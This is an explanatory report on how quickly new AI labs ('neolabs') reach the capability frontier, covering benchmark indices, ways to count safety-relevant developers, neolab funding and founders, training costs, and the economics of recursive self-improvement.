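# How fast new AI labs reach the frontier, and how many developers matter for safety

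## What counts as a new lab, the frontier and a safety-relevant developer

A small number of companies develop general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Several of these companies began when researchers left an established lab, raised money and set up a rival. OpenAI dates from 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Since about 2024, many founders have raised a billion dollars or more before they had much to sell, and the press calls their companies "neolabs". How fast these companies catch up with the leaders matters for AI safety because each developer of a very capable model decides for itself how to test, safeguard and release it. Laws and voluntary agreements also have to suit the number of such developers. When people disagree about that number, they are often counting different things.

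The word "neolab" is used loosely. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts by the forecasting company FutureSearch, covers six. They include Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024 and has raised about $8 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started in February 2025 and has raised more than $2 billion. The list also includes Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, although LeCun does not expect human-level AI to come from language models, and Discovery Loop, which FutureSearch expects to run its automated research mostly on other companies' models. For questions about the frontier, a new lab is one that develops its own general models or methods. This definition excludes startups that build products on a supplier's model and makes Discovery Loop a borderline case.

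The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached by a given date. A frontier developer trains models at or near that level.

### How a general model is made

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numerical settings) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Post-training then makes the model useful. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, and then used its own open-source software for the reinforcement learning.

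Training compute is the total arithmetic used to develop a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates pre-training compute as six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. For example, pre-training a model with 41 billion active parameters on 28.5 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 41 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training, failed runs and the many smaller experiments that precede a large run add to the total.

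That arithmetic requires large clusters of specialised chips, which few companies can buy or rent. Reflection AI, one of the neolabs, pays $150 million a month for computing capacity, according to FutureSearch. A developer also needs good data and people who have run large training jobs before. Cheaper ways to make a capable model include continuing to train a model whose parameters another company has published and training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), but these build on work that someone else has already paid for.

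### Two indices and their limits

Developers and outside testers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 41 of them according to its mid-2026 overview.

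*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. If models A and B took one test, and models B and C took another, then B's results link the two tests, and a statistical fit can put all three models on one scale. The fit assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

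C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The procedure estimates every C, D and s together from the results, so nobody has to decide which tests are hard. Epoch AI then rescales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Those two values are arbitrary, and only the differences between models are meaningful.

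Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. Developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models with published parameters) do so more aggressively. If so, they are further behind the closed leaders than their scores suggest. A narrow specialist model may score low even if it is excellent in its field. Because the fit uses all the data at once, new results also change the scores of old models. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 139.1 in a table from September 2026 and 138 on a later page. Finally, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and models that developers keep in-house often have no public results. The index therefore measures the frontier of tested models, which may be below the true frontier.

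The other widely cited measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the tests itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equal categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Most of the material is English text. The average is easy to understand, but every change to the tests moves every score, and Artificial Analysis changes them often. VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when the company introduced version 4.0 in January 2026. Versions 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0 followed before the end of October.

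Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, shows how this affects comparisons. The company promoted it as a model customers could adapt and did not present it as the strongest available, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. It scored 41 when it was released on 15 July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). FutureSearch later put it at about 25 on the rebased index, and Artificial Analysis' *Inkling* page now lists it at 12. The score fell because the index adopted harder tests and new weightings, not because the model got worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led in July with 60, had dropped to 50 by September. Comparing Inkling's current 12 with Fable's July score of 60 gives a gap of 48 points, but the gap within the July edition was 19.

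Equal scores can also mislead when they come from different editions of an index. GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in early 2026 and Fable 5 scored 50 in September, yet a single edition of the ECI puts the two models 16 points apart. A sound comparison therefore takes all its scores from one edition. For this reason, Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, records the index version and date beside each score. However, older models may lack a score in the new edition. The day after Raschka added version 5.0 scores, only 15 of his 110 entries had one.

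Small score differences deserve little weight, even within one edition. Artificial Analysis scored Inkling Small at 40 and Inkling at 41 in *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). Epoch AI reverses the order, with Inkling Small at 150.2 and Inkling at 148.7, and the margins of error overlap.

### From points to months

"Five points behind" means little to most people, so analysts convert scores into time. A model's lag is the number of months since the frontier stood where that model stands now. The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month, which gives

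lag in months = (frontier score − model's score) / 1.25

A model 5 points below the frontier is therefore 4 months behind. Epoch AI later estimated the slope at 14 points a year, measured from September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. At that rate, a 5-point gap equals 4.3 months, which is close enough to 4 months for most purposes.

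One can check the conversion without a trend line by looking up when the frontier first passed a given score. GPT-5 reached 150, just above Inkling's 148.7, eleven months before Inkling came out, and the formula also gives eleven months. The uncertainty is larger than this agreement suggests, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Inkling runs from 145.8 to 150.6, a spread of nearly five points, which is equivalent to about four months.

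The conversion from points to months does not hold for earlier years, because progress on the index was much slower before 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning came in. Among models without such reasoning, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so a 5-point gap meant a lag of ten months. A lab's lag in months can therefore shrink while its gap in points stays the same, because the leaders have sped up.

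A lag also doesn't predict when a lab will catch up. Suppose a lab is 10 points behind a frontier that improves by 15 points a year, which is a lag of 8 months. If the lab improves by 20 points a year, it gains 5 points a year on the frontier and needs two years to catch up.

### Reaching the frontier, and staying there

Claims that a lab "reached the frontier" usually rest on one of three tests. The loosest requires the lab's best model to be within six months of the leader, or about 7.5 points on the ECI. A stricter test requires the lab to be in the top five, and the strictest requires it to have held first place.

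The top-five test gives different results for models and for developers. When Artificial Analysis published version 4.3 of its index in September 2026, the five highest-scoring models came from just three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A place among the five best developers is easier to get, and that is what "top tier" normally has to mean if the question is about companies. FutureSearch requires a top-five place on a recognised index if a lab releases models. If a lab releases nothing, it accepts credible reporting and independent expert judgement instead. Without this second rule, Safe Superintelligence, which has chosen not to ship products, could never pass however good its work was, but the rule makes the result depend on leaks and on the choice of experts.

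Far fewer developers have held first place. Every model that set a new overall record on the ECI between March 2023 and August 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Leads have also been shorter since GPT-4, which led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months.

All three tests apply at a single point in time. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page ranks that model sixth of 102 at its release in April 2025 and 138th of the 248 that Epoch AI tracks now. The model did not change while the field advanced, and a lab that releases nothing new falls about one month further behind with each month that passes. To stay at the frontier, a lab has to pay for one large training effort after another, which is a heavier commitment than getting there once.

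### Three ways to count the developers that matter

A developer is safety-relevant if its choices alone could change the risk of severe harm from AI. For example, it might publish the parameters of a dangerous model or skip the test that would have exposed the danger. Nobody can measure safety relevance directly, so people use proxies to count these developers.

Counting by rank means including only the few leading developers, whatever their models can do. This is useful for concerns about abilities that no model has shown before, since the leading developers will probably encounter them first. The number of developers included barely changes over the years because the person counting chooses it in advance.

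A count by absolute capability is the number of developers that have passed a fixed level, ideally the level at which a model gives serious help with, say, a cyberattack. This count tends to grow, since a model a year behind the frontier can do roughly what the best model could do a year ago. But the level has to stay the same for counts from different dates to be comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six labs had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, up from two in early June. By the September edition of the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI were above 50. The count fell because a score of 50 had become harder to reach, not because any lab's models had become less capable.

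A count by legal scope includes the companies that a given statute covers. Legislators tend to define coverage by training compute, sometimes together with revenue, rather than by benchmark scores. A statute may therefore cover a company that has not yet published any results and exclude one that trained a strong model with little compute.

The tests that use scores can be compared directly with Epoch AI's September table. The results below use the best model each developer had released by 2 August 2026 and a conversion rate of 15 points a year.

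| Test | Developers that pass | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Anthropic | 1 |
| Within six months of the best score | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Alibaba | 4 |
| Five best developers | The same four and Google DeepMind | 5 |
| At or above GPT-5's score of August 2025 | The same five, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Thinking Machines | 10 |

Fifth place is uncertain because less than one point separates Google DeepMind from DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, well inside the margin of error. The bottom row covers developers with a model at GPT-5's level. Only OpenAI had one when GPT-5 came out, but at least ten developers did within a year. Thinking Machines is the only recent neolab among them, and its smaller model clears the threshold by a fifth of a point. People who accept every score in the table could still disagree about whether that company matters for safety. Someone worried about misuse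 of GPT-5-class models has to include it, while someone who expects the danger to come from the most advanced systems can leave it out for now.

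## The view that new labs will keep joining the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a small group of researchers with no product, and many neolab founders and investors expect other groups to repeat their success. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that specialises in AI, calls such companies "existence proofs", the examples investors cite when asked whether a new team can reach the frontier.

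The two examples support different claims, though. After a few years of broader exploration, OpenAI's founders bet on making one type of neural network, the transformer, much larger. Nobody had yet shown that this would work, so OpenAI's success suggests that a newcomer can reach the frontier with an unproven method. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI already convinced that scale mattered. Their success suggests that people who have built strong models at one lab can do so again at another.

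Few researchers can lead a frontier training project. In a report that appears in Chinese in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), the Silicon Valley venture firm Leonis Capital argues that money buys computing power but cannot easily produce another such researcher. Leonis guesses that a few thousand people worldwide could credibly lead training near the frontier. If they can leave an established lab and investors will pay for their chips, the lab risks losing much of what gave it its lead, and the number of frontier developers should keep rising.

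Radical expects that most neolabs will never reach the frontier, but that a single one that does may pay for an investor's whole portfolio. In a sceptical 2026 column for the technology news site GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni lists twelve labs with a combined valuation of about $127 billion. He calculates that if eleven of them return nothing, the twelfth would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion to give early-stage investors the tenfold return they aim for.

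Investors can back the whole group at those valuations while thinking that all twelve labs will probably fall short. If success means a company worth $1 trillion, an investor who buys all twelve for $127 billion breaks even with about a one-in-eight chance that one of them succeeds. This ignores later share issues, the years of waiting and any money recovered from the labs that fail.

The number of labs trying does make it more likely that at least one will reach the frontier. Suppose each of 40 labs had an independent 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. With a 1% chance each, it would be 33%. But the labs' chances are not independent, because all of them depend on investors continuing to fund them and on the leading labs not widening their lead. These shared risks make it more likely that every lab fails.

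### How large the wave is

Singh's October 2026 Business Standard article, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial offering, and slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations. Radical counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years.

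Growth between the two counts cannot explain the difference, because the larger count is older. Radical Ventures had published it by 23 June 2026, whereas The Economist's figure for Safe Superintelligence (SSI) includes Nvidia's investment that July. Radical's count covers a longer period, which explains part of the gap. Radical also uses a loose definition, a startup that pursues long-term technical breakthroughs, typically with founders from leading labs or universities. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded in 2025, had raised $16.2 billion by May 2026 according to Etzioni's figures, so including or omitting it could account for nearly all of the $17 billion difference.

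Radical also has a commercial interest in the subject. It has backed World Labs, Ricursive Intelligence, Periodic Labs and a dozen other model developers, and its article on neolabs ends by inviting founders to get in touch.

Other counts differ even more. The investment firm VC Cafe surveyed only ten labs, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Leonis's list covers China as well as the West and includes labs working on humanoid robots, military systems and drug discovery. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) list 86 AI labs in *The Neolab Wild West*, written for the venture firm NEA, which backs neolabs. But their list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

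| Count | Labs | Money | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC Cafe, September 2026 | 10 | $11.6 billion | Latest large disclosed rounds only |
| Etzioni, May 2026 | 12 | About $30 billion | Labs worth over $1 billion with no product on general sale |
| The Economist, by October 2026 | 29 | $23 billion | Founded over two years |
| Radical, by June 2026 | Over 40 | $40 billion | Three years, loose definition |
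| Leonis, by September 2026 | 119 | $94.3 billion | Investment since 2024, many fields, China included |

Radical puts the money raised by neolabs that pursue general intelligence at $15 billion, a smaller figure than these totals but a more useful one for judging who might join the frontier. That is a lot by past standards, since OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding and the launch of ChatGPT seven years later. But the frontier labs have now raised nearly $400 billion, so a new lab with a billion dollars, though well funded compared with the young OpenAI, has far less money than its present competitors.

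Investors have kept funding new labs since Radical's count. Four labs alone, SSI, Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, have raised about $8 billion in rounds reported from July to December 2026. Mirendil raised money especially quickly. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025 to build AI for scientific research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. The company launched in June with $200 million. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company raised another $1 billion in November, with Google among the investors.

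### Where the founders come from

Google DeepMind has supplied far more founders than any other lab. Radical counts over 40, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Etzioni's smaller sample shows the same pattern, with DeepMind alumni central to four of his twelve companies and OpenAI alumni to two. DeepMind staff were still founding companies in the autumn. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) describes one, and *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) describes another, which Thore Graepel, a co-creator of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, started in London.

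Some founders come from universities rather than big labs. Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student, took leave from his studies in September 2025 to start Flapping Airplanes, which looks for ways to train models on less data. By January it had $180 million and 11 employees, including a high-school student, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, started Noeri, according to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026). These cases fit the argument about portable knowledge less well, because academics have seldom run training on the scale of a frontier lab.

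Leonis finds that universities play a larger part than industrial labs in China, but people there also leave big companies to start their own. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026 and registered his own company in May. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) reports that by August investors valued it at about $2 billion, although it had no product. Huxiu found at least nine AI companies worldwide that had passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding in 2026, though some make robots rather than general models.

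These counts do not show what share of researchers leave to start a lab, because they don't include how many could have left. The closest available figure is Leonis's guess of a few thousand. Leonis's data covers 284 founders. If all of them came from a pool of 3,000, about 9.5% of the pool would have founded a lab, and with a pool of 5,000 the share would be under 6%. Both figures are probably too high, because many of the 284 work on robots or drugs and would never have led a frontier training run.

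Most departures don't produce a new lab. Sutskever was one of about a dozen top researchers OpenAI lost in early 2024, according to The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the prominent departures of Noam Shazeer and John Jumper from Google as moves between established labs. Such moves spread knowledge among existing competitors without adding new ones.

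### Six labs and their aims

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its "one goal and one product" is a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. The company raised $1 billion within four months. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had 16 employees, and a year later it still had fewer than 40, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Sutskever has said little about its research except that it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

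Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The lab has taken a more conventional path. It set out to build AI that people can work with through conversation and sight, and it promised open-source components for researchers and startups. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion in a seed round, a startup's first formal fundraising, at a valuation of $12 billion. Observer attributed much of the investors' confidence to Murati's reputation, because the company had not yet released a product.

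Reflection AI aims to build an open-source model. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, started the company in 2024. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, nearly all of the $2.1 billion it had raised in total by May 2026.

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years, having disagreed with Mark Zuckerberg over the company's direction. He has doubts about language models, so his Paris company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment and how an action would change it. In March 2026 it raised $1 billion, which Observer called Europe's largest seed round. The company plans to do research first and expects its models' early uses to be in factories and hospitals.

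David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher, also wants to move away from human text. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to train agents by trial and error in simulated environments so they can discover things people have never written down. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, with Nvidia and Google among the backers.

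Discovery Loop is the newest of the six. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, founded it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had all worked with him at Google. They announced it on 5 August, the day Alphabet reorganised its AI division. They aim to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment and learning from the result, starting with machine-learning research. On 2 December the company announced a $1.2 billion seed round, led by Radical and Khosla Ventures. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* puts the founding team at 43 people. Dean says each of them is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but Infobae notes that he published no data to support this.

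### Why researchers leave, and why some go back

Researchers in a large lab compete for computing time, and managers give most of it to whatever already works. Leonis thinks people leave when they believe strongly in an idea and their employer won't give them enough computing power to test it. One such idea is diffusion, in which a model produces whole blocks of text and then refines them, whereas nearly all leading models write one token at a time. Partners at Radical Ventures doubt that big labs will pursue diffusion for text, because the labs' current approach is still working so well. A researcher who believes in diffusion therefore has a good reason to go elsewhere.

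A well-funded neolab also offers some of the independence of a startup without the constant worry about money, and Radical Ventures thinks many candidates find this combination attractive. Timing matters too. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who raised $50 million for a diffusion lab called Inception, told the Wall Street Journal that it was "now or never".

But the same movement of researchers that creates new labs can also deplete them. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng announced her departure in July, making her the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She cited the toll on her health, and was reported days later to be rejoining OpenAI. If a lab's knowledge is held mainly by its staff,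 a lab of a few dozen people can lose much of it in a day, whereas a company with thousands of staff can usually absorb similar departures.

Investors know this, and large early rounds are partly a response. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* describes a seed round of $100 million or $200 million as a way to lock in a team of perhaps fifteen researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can hire them. A high valuation also helps, because it makes a startup's shares a plausible alternative to big companies' enormous pay packages. Leonis concludes that valuations have become a recruiting tool. If so, a neolab's high valuation may reflect the cost of hiring as much as the quality of its research.

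### Why Nvidia and Alphabet fund possible rivals

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, has invested in nine of Etzioni's twelve labs and 34 of the 119 on Leonis's list, more than any venture capital firm. It supplied $800 million of Reflection's $2 billion round. The Information explains this as a way to broaden Nvidia's customer base. OpenAI, xAI and Meta are among the biggest users of its chips, but they have been hedging by turning to other suppliers or designing their own chips. New labs that build on Nvidia's hardware would make it less dependent on those companies.

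Nvidia also gets back part of the money it invests. Radical estimates that computing typically takes up well over half of a neolab's spending, so a lab that takes Nvidia's investment is likely to spend much of it on Nvidia's chips. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) says that Nvidia gained access to SSI's work as well as a stake. (The companies did not disclose the size of the investment, so the usual $8 billion total for SSI relies on a press figure.) Because Nvidia can profit from a lab that never reaches the frontier, its investment is weak evidence that the lab will get there.

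Alphabet's investments in new labs are odder, since it owns Google DeepMind. Alphabet or Google has invested in SSI, Ineffable Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, the last of which took four of its best-known engineers. Alphabet also rents out computing power, and Leonis points out that large cloud companies can gain business from labs they fund. A stake may also make it easier for an incumbent to rehire former staff. When a neolab runs out of money, a larger company often hires its team and licenses its technology, which is known as an acquihire. Nvidia did this in 2026 with the team behind Essential AI.

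These motives make new labs easier to start, but they also tie many of those labs to companies that already dominate the industry. A lab that relies on Alphabet for money or on Nvidia for chips is formally a separate developer, but its investors may have considerable influence over whether it continues.

### What the money is evidence of

A funding round is evidence of what investors expect, but neolabs give investors little to base those expectations on. Leonis contrasts neolabs with biotechnology companies, whose value changes as their drugs pass or fail clinical trials. Neolabs have no comparable public tests, and only 16 of the 119 on Leonis's list disclose any revenue. Investors therefore look at the founders' records, recent hires, contracted computing power and private test results. They also look at how fast the valuation has been rising, which is circular. In late 2025, Thinking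 Machines sought money at a $50 billion valuation, about four times its previous one, without any public result that would explain the increase, and the round never closed.

Etzioni calls these companies "virgin unicorns", a unicorn being a private company valued at over $1 billion. He compares them with earlier startups that raised large sums on their founders' reputations, such as Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology in 2024. He thinks biotech is the closest parallel. He cites a study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016, which found that more than half failed but the group as a whole created over $100 billion in net value for shareholders. He objects to how neolabs are financed, because biotech investors pay in stages as results come in, whereas neolab investors provide a very large sum at the start.

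Investors reply, in Etzioni's account, that OpenAI once looked just as unpromising. It went seven years without a consumer product, then launched ChatGPT and grew from no revenue to more than $10 billion in about three years. No biotech company has grown that fast. Anthropic had no significant product in 2022 either. Investors who insisted on revenue first would have missed both companies.

This answers the complaint about products well, but it doesn't settle whether the new labs are making progress. OpenAI released three generations of its GPT models before ChatGPT, and outsiders could see each one improve on the last, but nearly half of the labs in The Economist's count have not published any code. The reply's examples are also all successful labs. Inflection, Adept and Character were young AI labs with strong teams, and Leonis cites all three as companies that could not carry on independently.

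A further difficulty is that many neolabs are not trying to repeat what Anthropic did. Etzioni finds that all twelve of his companies argue, in one form or another, that scaling up language models will not be enough. Experience of training large language models is less of an advantage for a lab like AMI or Ineffable, so the argument that departing researchers take their knowledge with them is weaker here. These labs have to rely on OpenAI's precedent, in which an unproven method turned out to work. A lab whose method works could overtake the leaders without ever having caught up with them on language models, but if none of the methods work, these labs will not reach the frontier despite their billions in funding. Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, expects the vast majority to end up with something only slightly better than what already exists, which he thinks is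 worth very little. In FutureSearch's median forecasts, none of the six labs described here reaches the frontier before 2031.

Even investors who like neolabs mostly expect them to fall short of the frontier. In Radical's optimistic case, a lab follows Anthropic's path and raises tens of billions of dollars. In its middle case, a larger company absorbs the lab's people and technology, or the lab is sold for its capabilities in a particular field. Joshi and colleagues argue that neolabs have the best chance in areas such as biology and materials, where a specialist can assemble data that general labs lack and check its results against experiments. Such a lab could earn its investors a large return without becoming a frontier developer.

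## The view that the frontier is closing to newcomers

Some forecasters think the new AI labs, or neolabs, have arrived too late. They argue that the cost of competing is growing faster than a newcomer can raise money, and that the leaders can increasingly pay it out of revenue. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could widen the gap before a newcomer has trained a strong model. FutureSearch, which holds a version of this view, concludes that people who fund neolabs "do not believe in recursive self-improvement" and expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has a serious model.

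### What it costs to compete

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what developers spent up to the end of 2023 to train 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. Each estimate covers the energy for the final training run and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. This cost had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at $40 million. At that rate of growth, frontier training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

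A newcomer needs far more money than the final training run costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. The cost of the run includes only a small part of that, because one run uses up little of the hardware's working life. Including experiments and failed attempts, developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. Pay and equity for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models that the researchers studied most closely.

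Since then, the leaders' spending has grown faster than the old trend. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they are not directly comparable with the cost of a training run. But most of Anthropic's computing does not serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. At that rate of about $1 billion a month, the $8 billion SSI has raised since 2024 would last about eight months, even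 if SSI spent it only on computing.

The gap in fundraising is just as large. Anthropic (2026) reports that it raised about $118 billion in November, before fees, through its stock market flotation and a private share sale. That is five times the $23 billion total that The Economist counted for 29 neolabs.

Leading labs can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom, which profits from the sale, agreed to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of that company's debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The company's other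 $4.5 billion of debt is unprotected and is repaid last, so its lenders demanded 8.5%.

In principle, a supplier could do the same for a neolab. Nvidia has already given SSI $5 billion and priority access to its next generation of chips, and the two companies say the deal will raise SSI's computing power about tenfold. But a lender needs someone to make the lease payments. Anthropic had billions of dollars in sales when it signed, whereas SSI has none, so the supplier would have to bear nearly all the risk.

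Renting avoids the upfront cost, but a lab can lose its lease or run out of money to pay for it. Either side can end Reflection AI's $150-million-a-month lease with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion. This is more than twice Etzioni's figure because it includes a March funding round that received little coverage. Even the higher total would cover only two and a half years of rent.

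### Revenue and reinvestment

Until recently, Anthropic also relied on investors to pay for its research. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept about 2 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. A year later it kept 66 cents, and its revenue had grown from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. That left almost $11 billion, more than the $5.9 billion it spent on computing for research, training and internal use. OpenAI is growing quickly too. Its annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

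Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* argues that heavy use helps a lab improve its models and tools, which then attract more users. Large labs also get discounts on computing and learn from each training run. Morningstar does not think these advantages are secure yet, and says developments such as open models near the frontier could undermine them.

The main weakness in this part of the argument is that the leaders have already committed much of the revenue they hope to earn. Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within a year, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. It can afford the first year, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic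 reports $567 million loss*. To afford the later years, it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* points out. Its quarterly revenue grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only about 1.5 between the second and third. If demand levelled off, Anthropic might have to cut its research or rent out computing power it could not use, and either would help newcomers.

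A lead in money does not guarantee a lead in models, either. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI's revenue that year was nearly three times as large. Yet by late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Anthropic may also finish the year with higher revenue than OpenAI. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that Anthropic's lead bank forecasts $53 billion, while OpenAI expects $35 billion, although the two companies account for some sales differently. A well-funded lab can therefore overtake a richer one, but both companies already had far more money than any neolab.

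### Can a leader keep the gains from faster research?

Recursive self-improvement could make the leaders' advantage much harder to overcome. But it would produce a lasting lead only if the gains built on one another and the leader kept them from competitors.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether the gains build on one another. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. On the other hand, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economists ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In their basic model, this happens when

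a + b × c > 1

Here, a is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms are 1% better and AI's help stays the same. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, a is below 1. The pace rises by b per cent when AI is 1% more capable, and AI becomes c per cent more capable when algorithms are 1% better. If a were 0.4, for example, the loop through AI (b × c) would have to contribute more than 0.6 to bring the total above 1.

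Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the ECI makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. A five-point improvement would therefore raise research productivity by about 54%, rather than doubling it as it would at 15% a point. The estimate suggests that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the economists stress that the data is poor and the return has been rising, so they do not rule out that progress could soon become self-sustaining.

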